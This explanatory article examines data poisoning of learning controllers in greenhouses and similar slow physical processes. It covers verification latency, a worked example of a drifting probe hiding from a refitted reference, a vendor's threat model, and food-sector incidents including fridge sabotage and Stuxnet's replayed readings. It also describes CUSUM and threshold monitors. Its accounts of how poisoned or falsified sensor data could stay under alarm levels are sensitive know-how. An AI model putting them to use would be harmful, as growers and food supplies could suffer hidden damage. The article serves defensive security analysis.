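# Data poisoning of learning systems that control slow physical processes

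## Slow processes, learning controllers and corrupted sensor data

Data poisoning is the falsification of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model becomes wrong. It takes a particular form in cyber-physical systems, which use computers, sensors and actuators to run a physical process such as heating a building, treating water or growing a crop. Some of these systems keep learning while they run. Software refits a model of the process to sensor data every day or every week, and a controller acts on the refitted model. If someone falsifies the sensor data, the refitted model can misrepresent the process.

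Slow processes also make a learning system's errors harder to catch early. An engineer can compare a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand with the real demand a day later, but a grower whose software controls a lettuce crop has to wait until harvest to measure the yield. By then the software's decisions are weeks old and can't be reversed. An error that enters the model early may last the whole growing cycle.

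### Three loops in one greenhouse

A modern greenhouse uses sensors to measure air temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and adjusts them with heating pipes, vents and a carbon dioxide supply. If it also has software that learns, three feedback loops run at once, at very different speeds.

The control loop reads the sensors and sets the heating and vents in a cycle that takes seconds to minutes. *A model-free control strategy for an experimental greenhouse* (2014) describes an 80-square-metre plastic greenhouse at the University of Toulon where a microcomputer controls air temperature and humidity and samples once a minute. Newer designs compute more at each step and take longer steps. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) simulates a tomato greenhouse in five-minute steps, and *Reinforcement Learning-based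 Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* (Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lettuce greenhouse in fifteen-minute steps. Both use model predictive control. At each step the computer uses a model of the greenhouse and a weather forecast to work out the best sequence of heating and ventilation for the next hour or the next six hours. It applies only the first move, which depends on the model as much as on the readings, then starts over with fresh readings.

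The retraining loop, which takes days to weeks, refits the model or the controller to the logged readings. For industrial processes that drift slowly, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes daily or weekly retraining as typical, or retraining only when prediction errors stay high. Online learning means updating a model repeatedly from data that arrive while it is in use. Some engineers reserve the term for updates after every sample, but a model refitted weekly is also vulnerable to corrupted data, although it updates less often.

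The grower learns the yield only at harvest. Lettuce takes about 40 days from planting in these studies, and a tomato fruit needs 40 to 60 days to develop.

In Mallick and colleagues' simulation, the controller makes 3,840 decisions over one lettuce crop, which yields a single harvest weight. The learning algorithm adjusts the controller only once per crop, using stored data from the last three crops, and changes each parameter by at most 5% at a time. Training ran for 100 crops, which would take about eleven years in a real greenhouse at 40 days per crop.

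The climate changes quickly while the crop grows slowly, which is also a reason to use a learning controller. In van Laatum and colleagues' tests on 25 simulated days, a conventional controller that planned one hour ahead earned less than a third of the crop revenue of a version guided by a learned policy. The conventional controller probably closed the screens to keep the climate within limits, which blocked light that the crop needed. The learned policy adds an estimate of what today's growth will be worth later. If that estimate is wrong, the next hour's readings may not reveal the error.

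### What growers cannot measure during growth

Air temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide are easy to measure in a greenhouse, but crop weight is harder. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* (Msaad, Harraway and McAllister, 2025) notes that even expert growers have no direct access to the current dry weight of their lettuce. Weighing a crop while it grows takes costly weight sensors or cameras with good image software, and *Plant Performance in Precision Horticulture* (2023) reports that this was still not standard even in sophisticated greenhouses.

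Cameras can help measure a crop's weight, but little else. In the vertical-farm tomato model of *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026), biomass is the only measurable state. One hidden state is the cumulative temperature, which governs how far the crop has developed, and another governs when it begins to age. The tomato model that van Laatum and colleagues use has 27 state variables, including the carbohydrates in the leaves, stem and fruits. A greenhouse may lack a sensor even for canopy temperature, according to *Differentiable Physics-based Greenhouse Simulation* (2022).

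So software has to infer the unmeasured quantities from the measured ones. The simplest example is cumulative temperature. Because it is a running total, a small constant error in one air probe makes the total less accurate every day.

The control studies mostly avoid this problem. Mallick and colleagues assume a perfect estimate of the greenhouse's state at every step, and Msaad and colleagues give their controllers the dry weight, which growers do not have. Van Laatum and colleagues assume full state information and perfect weather forecasts, and say that their results are therefore an upper bound. These assumptions are fair for comparing algorithms, but they remove from the simulation the point where corrupted sensor data would enter. For instance, Mallick and colleagues' controller learns from the gain in dry weight over each fifteen-minute step, and in a working greenhouse that gain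 would itself be an estimate from sensors.

### Why the models keep changing

Even a carefully checked model becomes less accurate if it is never updated, because the greenhouse changes. A bench of seedlings and a full canopy shade the floor differently and give off different amounts of water, so the same heating produces a different humidity in week ten than in week one. The seasons also change, vents stiffen and glass gets dirty. Even before these changes, greenhouse prediction models are inherently inaccurate, according to Mallick and colleagues, because the real system is complex and the weather uncertain. Their controller started with parameters up to 20% off. During its first crop, the humidity was over the limit for practically the entire cycle, but after 100 crops of learning it went over only a few times. Some designs are built to be updated, such as the neural-network simulator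 in *IGrow* (2021), which takes in climate, crop and control data incrementally.

Concept drift is a genuine change over time in the process that a model describes. *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from real drift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes. An unusually hot June is virtual drift if the greenhouse responds to heat as it did before. A new boiler is real drift because it changes how the greenhouse responds to its heating controls.

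*Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) uses 162 motor-years of field data from 45 ship propulsion motors and a model that predicts the temperature of each motor's windings. It tracks the residual, which is the difference between the measured and predicted temperatures. On several ships the residuals suddenly shifted, in one case from around zero to around −7, and stayed there. The shifts occurred because maintenance crews had changed the cooling, not because anything had failed.

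Tveten and Stakkeland then inserted 1,000 simulated overheating faults into the data. Where the drift made motors run warmer, a detector that did not adapt raised 189 false alarms, while two that did raised 4 and 10. The non-adaptive detector missed fewer faults in these motors, 58 against 95 for the adaptive ones. Where the drift made motors run cooler, it missed more, 68 against 30. A crew will soon ignore a monitor that raises 189 false alarms, so switching off the learning is not an obvious defence against poisoning.

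Tveten and Stakkeland also identify the worst case for any such method, in which the model adapts to a real fault and thereby hides it. To guard against this, they leave the most recent data out of the adjustment, ideally covering a period longer than any overheating event could last. This works because a fault in a ship's motor develops within hours, while they count a change as drift only if it lasts more than a day. In a greenhouse, a bad probe and a growing crop can both change the readings over weeks, so how long a change lasts does little to distinguish them.

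### Poisoning, evasion, injection and plain faults

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to an already trained model so that it gives a wrong answer, but the model itself stays unchanged. Suppose that a greenhouse uses a model to spot leaf disease in photographs. Altering today's photograph so that the model misses the disease is evasion, while altering the archive from which next month's version will learn is poisoning.

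In control engineering, false data injection is an attack that falsifies the measurements sent to a controller without changing the controller's model or rules. A greenhouse thermostat that receives a false temperature reading, for example, will heat too much or too little until the correct reading is restored. The thermostat then works as before, although the crop may already be damaged.

Sensors can give wrong readings without an attacker. *A Coupled Physics-Informed Neural Network for Greenhouse Climate State Reconstruction* (Biswas, 2026) lists the usual causes as failed sensors, broken communication, calibration drift, maintenance and noise. Cheap networked sensors are especially prone to faults. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (2021) notes that staff clean and recalibrate the critical instruments often, while the many others go long periods without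 either. A learning algorithm can receive the same number from a fault as from an attack. A second probe from a different maker is a decent check on accidental faults, because the two seldom drift by the same amount in the same week. It is a weaker check on an attack, because an attacker who has reached one probe may well have reached the other.

NIST places poisoning in a training stage and evasion in a deployment stage, which suits a model that is trained, tested and then shipped. A controller that retrains on its own log has no boundary between the two stages. One false temperature reading first makes the controller heat wrongly for five minutes, which is false data injection, and then enters the log as training data. The second effect lasts longer. In a scheme like Mallick and colleagues', which stores the records of three crops, those of a corrupted crop remain available for the next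 two updates as well, some 80 days after the sensor is repaired.

Which data the attacker can reach also matters. NIST distinguishes attackers who control the labels, meaning the correct answers in the training data, from those who control only the inputs. In a greenhouse, the inputs come from probes and the label comes from a scale at harvest. An attacker who can alter the probes but not the scale leaves one measurement uncorrupted, but it isn't available until harvest.

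### Verification latency

Ground truth is the real outcome against which anyone can check a model, and verification latency is the time until it arrives. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, define it for an input x and its true outcome y as

V = T(y) − T(x),

where T gives the moment at which each became available. The literature distinguishes three cases. Latency is null when V = 0 and the answer comes with the question. It is intermediate when V is positive but finite, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) adds that the delay may be constant or random. It is infinite, or "extreme", when the answer never comes.

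One greenhouse can have all three kinds of latency: null, intermediate and infinite. A model that predicts the air temperature five minutes ahead can be checked five minutes later, so its latency is effectively null. A model that predicts yield has intermediate latency, which in a 40-day crop ranges from about 39 days for a decision on day 1 to one day for a decision on day 39. All these decisions share the same harvest weight, so a poor yield alone does not show which week's decisions caused it. Latency is infinite for the canopy temperature if the greenhouse has no canopy sensor.

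Infinite latency can also arise when a model's own decisions determine which labels ever appear. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of lenders, who find out whether an applicant repays only if they accepted the application. Similarly, a greenhouse harvest shows the yield under the climate that the controller chose, but the yield under a different climate is never observed.

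Even in the null case, a prompt check can miss corrupted sensor data, which is probably the most important point about latency for poisoning. A temperature forecast is soon checked against the next reading from the same probe. If the probe is wrong, the forecast and its ground truth share the error, and the model still scores well. Checks that don't rely on that probe are slower.

Research has concentrated on the easier cases, in which true values arrive quickly. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) describes intermediate latency as common in real applications but little studied. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* reports that one published method for retraining on drifting sensor data needs the true values immediately or very soon. Even in factories, where results come sooner than in farming, *Open-Ended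 Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) says that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining take hours or days, during which a biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

### A drifting probe, worked through

In a hypothetical greenhouse, a crop takes 12 weeks to grow. One air temperature probe develops a fault that no attacker caused. It begins to read too high, and the error grows by 0.1 °C each week.

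The controller keeps the probe reading at its target, so the display shows the right temperature all season while the real air slowly gets colder. The grower can notice this only by comparing the probe with something else, here a reference model that predicts the air temperature from the heat supplied, the vent opening and the weather outside. Software raises an alarm when the probe reading and the prediction differ by more than 0.5 °C.

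For the comparison, the grower can fit the reference once, while the probe is known to be good, and leave it fixed. Alternatively, the software can refit the reference every week to the latest readings so that it keeps up with the growing crop.

| End of week | Probe's true error | Gap to fixed reference | Gap to weekly refitted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 3 | 0.3 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.1 °C |
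| 5 | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 6 | 0.6 °C | 0.6 °C (alarm) | 0.1 °C |
| 9 | 0.9 °C | 0.9 °C | 0.1 °C |
| 12 | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C | 0.1 °C |

Against the fixed reference, the gap reaches 0.5 °C in week 5 and triggers the alarm in week 6, when it first exceeds 0.5 °C. Against the refitted reference, the gap never exceeds 0.1 °C, because each refit includes the previous week's error in the reference and leaves only the error added since. At harvest, after 12 updates, the probe is 1.2 °C off, and there has been no alarm.

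The crop responds to accumulated temperature. If the error grows steadily from zero to 1.2 °C over 84 days, it averages 0.6 °C, and the plants receive about 50 degree-days less warmth than the log records. By the end of week 6, the shortfall is only about 13 degree-days. Because the shortfall grows with the square of time, an alarm halfway through this period prevents three quarters of the loss if someone acts on it.

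A lower alarm level would not fix the refitted reference, because it would have to be below 0.1 °C, where ordinary noise would set off the alarm constantly. But the example makes the fixed reference look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that only the probe changed. In a real greenhouse, the crop canopy fills in over those 12 weeks and a fixed reference becomes outdated, as it did for the ship motors. An alarm in week 6 would then mean that either the probe or the greenhouse had changed, and somebody would have to check with a calibrated thermometer to find out which.

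The same loss of evidence occurs in software that learns much faster. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used online learner, a collection of decision trees that updates with every example and replaces outdated trees. The researchers attached an external alarm that added up the learner's mistakes, then changed the task abruptly so that the error rate jumped by 33 percentage points. The alarm never went off in 100 runs, because the learner recovered before enough mistakes accumulated. When the researchers blocked the replacement of trees, the alarm detected the change in 49 of 100 runs. A more sensitive alarm did worse on larger changes, missing 8% of those that raised the error rate by 33 points and 96% of those that raised it by 50.

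That experiment used sudden changes and correct labels that arrived immediately, so it is only loosely comparable to the drifting probe. The greenhouse is worse off. Minato and colleagues' learner erased the evidence of a change by learning the new task correctly, whereas the refitted reference erases it by learning the probe's error. The first measurement that could correct that error is the weight of the crop.

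## What threat models and incident records show about systems in use

Commercial growers already use software that learns from greenhouse sensors. Vakhnovskyi (2026), the founder of one vendor of such software, published a long threat model in *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems*. A threat model is a systematic list of the ways an attacker could harm a system, whether or not anyone has tried them. This one covers greenhouses, vertical farms and other indoor growing rooms.

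### One vendor's platform and 123 threats

The threat model is based on IOGRUCloud, a climate-control platform that ran in more than 30 commercial facilities across eight US climate zones from 2017 to 2024. A typical growing zone has 20 to 40 sensors and 8 to 15 actuators connected to an on-site controller.

Vakhnovskyi describes four places where the platform learns. A small neural network tunes the climate controller. An anomaly detector, which raises an alarm at unusual readings, retrains on recent data. An energy-saving program uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial, which actions earn the highest numerical reward. Cloud software shares what one facility has learned with the others. Most of the learning controllers described so far ran only in simulation, so this platform is better evidence that retraining loops exist in working greenhouses.

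Vakhnovskyi looked for threats using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threat classes: spoofing (posing as someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving proof of who acted), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have). He divided the platform into 25 parts, including ten types of sensor, five types of actuator and the on-site controller, and checked each part for all six classes. He found 123 threats, and tampering was the largest class, with 28.

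He then scored each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a total between 5 and 50. Forty-seven threats scored 40 or more, which counts as critical. He also matched the threats to 19 techniques in a public catalogue of real attacks on industrial control systems.

The finding most relevant to poisoning is that nine of the ten communication methods between the field devices and the controller have neither authentication nor encryption. A controller using one of these nine methods can't verify that a reading came from the probe.

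The total of 123 means little by itself because it depends a lot on how finely the analyst divides the system. Vakhnovskyi cites an earlier threat model of smart greenhouses that listed 126 threats without covering the cloud or machine learning, and one of field farming that listed 58.

The ten highest-scoring threats concern worker safety, unauthorised commands, the supply chain and trouble with regulators, and Vakhnovskyi considers all ten fixable with existing technology. One of them affects the learning software, but the attacker would replace the shared models in the cloud outright rather than falsify sensor data. Slow poisoning may rank lower partly because none of the five scores measures how long the damage would stay hidden from the grower. The "discoverability" score measures how easily an attacker would find the weakness.

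### The machine-learning threats

Vakhnovskyi describes five threats to the learning components separately.

The first concerns the tuner, a neural network that adjusts the platform's climate controllers. These are PID controllers, the most common industrial type. A PID controller corrects the heating or cooling based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and three numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts to each. The network keeps adjusting the gains as data arrive, so it is an online learner. Vakhnovskyi argues that biased readings over days or weeks could lead it to gains that work in calm conditions but leave the controller close to instability. The climate would look normal until an ordinary disturbance, such as an opened door, made it swing. An engineer who investigated afterwards might well attribute the bad gains to model drift.

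Vakhnovskyi also says that the tuner has stability guarantees, meaning a mathematical proof that the controlled climate will settle instead of oscillating. He does not explain how the threat could succeed despite these guarantees, though false measurements may violate the assumptions behind such proofs.

If someone gradually falsified the data on which the anomaly detector retrains, the range it treats as normal could widen to include conditions it would once have flagged. The weekly refitted reference in the drifting-probe example failed in much the same way, but because of a fault. Vakhnovskyi adds that genuine concept drift helps hide an attack, since the detector must accept some gradual change to be useful. He builds on experiments with water-treatment detectors, but those experiments hid attacks from a detector that had already been trained, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

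The energy-saving program receives a reward for low energy costs and a stable climate. Someone who falsified that reward could steer the program towards choices that save energy but slowly reduce the quality of the crop. The grower's performance figures would improve, and only an inspection of the crop would reveal the problem, after a delay that Vakhnovskyi puts at weeks.

Sharing models between facilities creates a different risk, because one compromised facility could send a corrupted update to all the others. Indoor-farming networks are small, with 5 to 30 facilities by one estimate, and typically combine updates by simple averaging. If each facility counts equally, one facility supplies between 3% and 20% of the result, compared with a millionth for one phone in a network of a million.

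The remaining threat is a growing schedule whose individual items look acceptable but which harms the specific crop at its current stage. Vakhnovskyi presents this as the first attack in which the classifier being fooled is a living organism rather than a computer model, though this stretches the term "classifier". The attack is sabotage through commands that would pass a monitor's checks, not data poisoning, because no model learns anything false.

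### How much weight the threat model can bear

Vakhnovskyi derived the five threats by combining known attacks on machine learning with the physics, biology and economics of indoor farming. He reports no tests of them on the platform or on a simulated greenhouse, although the platform includes a simulator for trying out crop recipes. He calls the threats novel in the sense that they are new to this industry. It is still unknown whether they would work, or how much access and time they would take.

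Vakhnovskyi is also the founder and chief executive of IOGRU, the company behind the platform. An outsider could hardly have described the tuner and the retraining schedule in such detail, but the model covers one company's design as its owner sees it. He acknowledges the single-vendor limit and the subjectivity of the risk scores. The scores so far are his alone. He had planned a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives its judgements over several rounds, but did not complete it before submitting the paper.

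The same paper surveys the security of ten vendors of indoor-farming systems, not including IOGRU. It found one published software vulnerability among them, no rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and no certificates under the main industrial security standard. Vakhnovskyi concludes from the single vulnerability that hardly anyone has looked, not that the products are safe. This is reasonable, and the same caution applies to the lack of reports of poisoned controllers.

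The threat model is best read as a list of well-informed hypotheses. It shows that a commercial platform has the components poisoning would need and that false readings could reach them. It can't be used to estimate how often anyone will attempt an attack. The defences it proposes, such as keeping an anomaly model from the day the facility opened, are also untested.

### False farm data in earlier reports

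*Threats to Precision Agriculture* (2018), a report from the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, describes eight hypothetical scenarios. A team from US government agencies and industry, supported by the Department of Homeland Security, developed them after interviewing farmers and equipment makers. In one scenario, rogue data enters sensor networks that feed an automated decision system or a machine-learning system. For example, a soil-moisture sensor fails, or a neighbour hacks it, and the irrigation floods a field that needed no water. In another example, false readings disrupt the climate or the feeding in an automated dairy barn.

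The team expected the harm to come quickly, "in a short amount of time". Both examples are false data injection, because no model changes.

Elsewhere the same team warned that, even without an attacker, freak weather or biased data could lead to a bad model when machine learning is poorly vetted. They called this a near-horizon threat that would grow in importance. By 2018 the team had described both attackers who falsify sensor data and models that learn the wrong thing from bad data, but as separate problems. Vakhnovskyi's contribution is mostly to connect them.

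The scenario that the team rated most damaging overall needs no access to a farm's equipment. Someone publishes fake herd records that appear to show an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, and markets and trading partners react. Disproving the outbreak could take weeks, because vets would have to account for every animal and wait for laboratory results. The scenario involves no learning software, but it is a case of verification latency, because the damage accumulates until the true state of the herds is known.

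Recent academic surveys also treat false sensor signals and data poisoning as separate problems. *A Perspective on Security of Smart Farming* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2025) divides a farm's technology into sensing, network, cloud and application layers. It places false sensor signals in the sensing layer, where they cause an immediate wrong action such as unnecessary heating. It discusses data poisoning in the application layer, mainly as a problem for large language models. In its example, an insider corrupts the training data of a crop-advice model, which then gives farmers bad advice. The paper supports this with laboratory research showing that a small number of poisoned examples can corrupt a language model.

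This division into layers fits a self-tuning greenhouse badly, as does NIST's separation of training from deployment, because the greenhouse's sensing layer supplies its training data. A security team that worked through such a survey layer by layer could protect the probes against sudden false readings and the advice model against corrupted text, but never check what the climate controller had learned from last month's log.

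### What attackers have done so far

Recorded attacks on food and farming look very different from these scenarios. Most are ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's computers or steal its data and demand payment. *State of the Threat* (2026), from the industry threat-sharing group Food and Ag-ISAC, reports 295 ransomware incidents in the sector in 2025, 29% more than in 2024. From January to July 2026 there were 227, up from 140 in the same months of 2025.

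These totals are less steady than the percentages suggest. December 2025 contributed 80 of that year's 295 incidents, while July had only 10. The total also depends on the source, since Vakhnovskyi quotes 265 for 2025. The direction is still fairly clear. Within manufacturing, food and beverage companies were the second hardest hit in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the security company Dragos, reported in FoodProcessing's *Manufacturing accounts for 69% of industrial ransomware incidents*.

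Few attackers seem to target food companies in particular. Food and Ag-ISAC describes the attacks as largely opportunistic: criminals scan for exposed systems, buy access or send deceptive emails, then extort whichever companies are vulnerable. The attacks can still disrupt physical operations, as in 2021, when ransomware at the meat company JBS shut down a fifth of US beef processing. JBS paid an $11 million ransom.

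*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compiles 30 cases from July 2011 to April 2023, counting repeated attacks on one organisation as a single case. The cases include stolen customer data, malware in restaurant payment terminals, ransomware, and a flood of traffic that blocked a food-delivery service. Even where farm technology was involved, the attackers were after data. A 2014 breach at Monsanto affected about 1,300 farmers who used its precision-planting equipment, and exposed customers' card details and employees' records.

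In October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. The Paris prosecutor's office put the number of victims at around 700, according to Martin (2026), *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*. A second wave on the night of 1 November reached about a dozen countries. *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* (2026), a summary from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that food spoiled and some equipment caught fire.

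The attackers also altered the alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff would not notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), which relays an investigation by the security company Sekoia. The concealment lasted only about that long. At a butcher's shop in Athens, staff on the 4 a.m. shift noticed the problem, and a technician regained control two hours later with the meat unharmed, according to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). In Belgium, one installation company was sending out technicians by 1 a.m.

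On 9 November, four weeks after the first wave, French authorities attributed the operation to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) also mentions attempted attacks on British meat-processing sites.

The supermarket attacks are relevant to greenhouses because they show that someone is willing to sabotage temperature control in the food supply and that much of the equipment is easy to reach. Many of the controllers were old products that were connected directly to the internet and no longer received security updates. The attacks did not depend on a learning model, and they were crude enough that thawed food quickly made them obvious. Staff would have no comparably visible sign that a greenhouse was running half a degree too cold.

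### Sabotage that looked like faulty equipment

Two older cases show that physical sabotage can go unexplained for months even when people see the damage.

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps failed to run when they should have, and alarms did not reach the central computer. The radio control system was new, so engineers first looked for installation faults. After monitoring the radio messages, they concluded that someone was sending false commands. The sender was a former employee of the contractor that had installed the system. By the time police caught him in April, after about three months, some 800,000 litres of raw sewage had spilled into parks and waterways.

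Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges by changing the speed of their drives, and during the attack it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Centrifuges were failing in unusual numbers by the start of 2010. Security researchers discovered the software that June and worked out in the autumn what it did to the drives.

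At both sites, the staff had a plausible innocent explanation, because new control systems often have early faults and centrifuges break. A greenhouse has far more such explanations, including a cloudy month, a fungus, a weak batch of seed, a worn boiler and concept drift.

Neither Stuxnet nor the Maroochy attack involved a learning system, and in one respect poisoning would be harder to prove. Investigators could take the Stuxnet software apart, and the Maroochy engineers could record messages that no legitimate station had sent. After a poisoning, the main evidence might be a log of plausible-looking temperatures. Without an independent measurement from the same weeks, nobody could show that the true temperatures had been different. Retraining may also have overwritten the corrupted model unless someone kept old versions.

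These cases are limited precedents for poisoning a slow process. The Maroochy attacker sent commands repeatedly, and each one gave the engineers another chance to catch him. But a grower who finds a poor yield after 40 days has only one number to go on, and will probably have replanted before anyone thinks to investigate.

### How much missing reports prove

Vakhnovskyi cites no field case of a poisoned greenhouse controller, though one would have helped his argument. He supports the machine-learning threats with laboratory research alone. Li and colleagues' example of a poisoned crop-advice model is hypothetical.

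The incident counts can't show whether a controller in use has been poisoned. Food and Ag-ISAC's figures cover only ransomware, so they would not include a poisoned controller. Kulkarni and colleagues include only attacks that someone has identified, disclosed and documented. If a grower mistook a poisoning for a bad season, it would be left out because no one had identified it as an attack.

The weight of a missing report depends on how likely a report would have been. Suppose that each poisoning has a probability q of ever becoming public, independently of the others. If there have been n poisonings, the probability of no report at all is

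P(no report) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

For the supermarket attacks, q was close to 1, so a year without such reports is good evidence of a year without such attacks. A slow poisoning is reported only if the grower notices the loss, suspects the data, finds proof and makes the case public. If each of these steps had an even chance, which is an invented figure and perhaps a generous one, q would be 1/16. Ten poisonings would then go entirely unreported about half the time, and it would take nearly 50 for the probability of no reports to fall below 5%.

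The evidence suggests that data poisoning is hard to notice or suspect because, as Vakhnovskyi explains, a badly tuned controller looks like drift and a corrupted reward can improve the performance figures. It is also hard to prove, because few farms have the skills to do so. Galal (2026) points out in *Provenance, Not Behaviour* that a farm, unlike an office network, has no security staff on site.

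Intrusion detection software might make up for that, but Galal also found that much of the evidence for it is flawed. The standard test dataset for such software, Edge-IIoTset, contains normal and malicious network traffic from a laboratory installation with real sensors, and published detectors score above 99% on it. The files record a missing value as "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attacks. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by learning this difference, and five of six standard methods did. After Galal removed the difference, the same methods scored between 0.70 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

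Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings and tested the detectors on traffic from types of device that were absent from their training data. They worked well on unfamiliar soil and water sensors, but on the traffic that operates pumps and valves, one of the best methods fell from over 99% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The attack most relevant here, interception that alters readings on their way to the controller, makes up only 1,229 of the dataset's more than one million rows. The detectors are also designed to flag unusual network traffic, and Vakhnovskyi notes that a compromised but genuine device sends traffic that looks normal, whatever values it reports.

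Kulkarni and colleagues also note that some organisations prefer not to report attacks, and that the FBI sometimes withholds victims' names. They cite annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which record a total of 397 security incidents in the sector between 2015 and 2023. Their own paper documents 30 cases. Definitions differ, but the gap suggests that most incidents are never publicly described. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) reports that the two US agencies responsible for the sector had only partly met, or had not met, five legal requirements on information sharing and emergency preparedness. Both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money.

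None of this is evidence that poisonings have happened, and there are good reasons to expect few of them. Vakhnovskyi's platform runs in about 30 facilities, and a controller that doesn't learn can't be poisoned. Ransomware gangs have little use for an attack that the victim never notices, because the victim has no reason to pay. A saboteur who wants quick damage has easier methods, as the supermarket attacks showed. That leaves people who would gain from a loss that nobody investigates, such as a competitor, a resentful technician or a state preparing for a later conflict. There are probably few such attackers, but they are also the least likely to reveal what they did.

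The absence of reported incidents is stronger evidence against large attacks than against small ones. If someone corrupted a model shared by 30 facilities, and yields fell at all of them in the same month despite different weather, the vendor could compare the sites and would have strong reason to suspect the model. The vendor could not make that comparison if the attack spoiled a single harvest at one greenhouse.

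A grower who suspects foul play should be cautious for the same reason. If a poisoned controller produces results like those of a bad season, almost all such results will come from bad seasons, because bad seasons are common and poisonings are at most rare. A poor yield is a reason to check the probes against a calibrated instrument. This check would reveal an ordinary fault as readily as a falsified reading, provided the problem is still present.

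## What a monitor with a trusted model of the plant can detect

A calibrated thermometer can expose a false probe only while somebody holds it next to the probe. For the rest of the season, a greenhouse has to rely on software that compares each reading with a prediction. Control engineers have studied such monitors in detail, mostly assuming that the defender has a correct model of the process that nobody can alter. Falsifying readings is then evasion or false data injection rather than poisoning. Because the model stays correct, the results are close to the best that a monitor could achieve in a system that learns.

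### Comparing readings with predictions

Most of these studies describe the plant, which is the engineers' word for the process under control, with two linear equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts time steps. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the condition of the plant, such as the temperatures of a greenhouse's air, floor and heating pipes. The list u contains the commands to the heating and vents, and y contains the sensor readings. The matrix A determines how the present state affects the next state, B determines how the commands affect the next state, and C determines which parts of the state the sensors measure. Fuller versions add random noise to both equations.

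The monitor uses the model to predict each reading, ŷ(k), and then calculates the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Suppose a greenhouse keeps 90% of its temperature difference from the outdoors from one step to the next, and each unit of heating adds 0.5 °C. If the air is now 10 °C warmer than outdoors and the heater runs at two units, the model predicts a difference of 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 °C at the next step. If the sensor reports a difference of 10.7 °C, the residual is 0.7 °C, which could come from noise, a flaw in the model, a faulty sensor or an attacker.

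Few models of real plants come from physics alone. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues note in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011) that for most industrial processes such models are difficult to derive and hard to justify economically, so engineers often fit A, B and C to recorded data with software from the control vendors. Even a fixed model was therefore usually fitted to data once, and it is only as trustworthy as that data.

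### Threshold tests and tests that accumulate evidence

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) calls this a stateless test because it ignores earlier residuals. A stateful test adds up evidence over time, so a small but persistent residual can eventually cause an alarm. The vast majority of detectors in the paper's survey of earlier research were stateless.

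The best-known stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes with every sample:

S ← max(0, S + |r| − b), with an alarm when S > τ

The test subtracts the allowance b from the size of the residual, |r|, at each step, and τ is the alarm level. If |r| is constant and greater than b, the alarm comes after about τ / (|r| − b) samples. The table uses b = 0.5 and τ = 5.

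| Steady residual | Added to S per sample | Samples until alarm | Time if sampled every 5 minutes | Time if sampled daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | about 5 | under half an hour | 5 days |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | about 25 | about 2 hours | 25 days |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | about 50 | about 4 hours | 50 days |
| 0.5 or less | nothing | never | never | never |

A stateless test with its threshold at 1 would flag the residual of 1.5 immediately but never flag 0.7. The last column matters for slow processes because, if a greenhouse takes only one measurement a day, a residual of 0.6 would trigger the alarm ten days after a 40-day lettuce crop was harvested.

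In practice, b has to be larger than the average residual of a healthy plant. Suppose that noise and small flaws in the model give residuals with an average size of 0.4. With b = 0.5, S tends to fall back to zero after each disturbance. With b = 0.3, S rises by 0.1 per sample on average, so it causes a false alarm after about 50 samples and repeatedly after that. Raising τ only makes these alarms less frequent. A poor model or a noisy sensor therefore forces the defender to raise b and tolerate larger errors.

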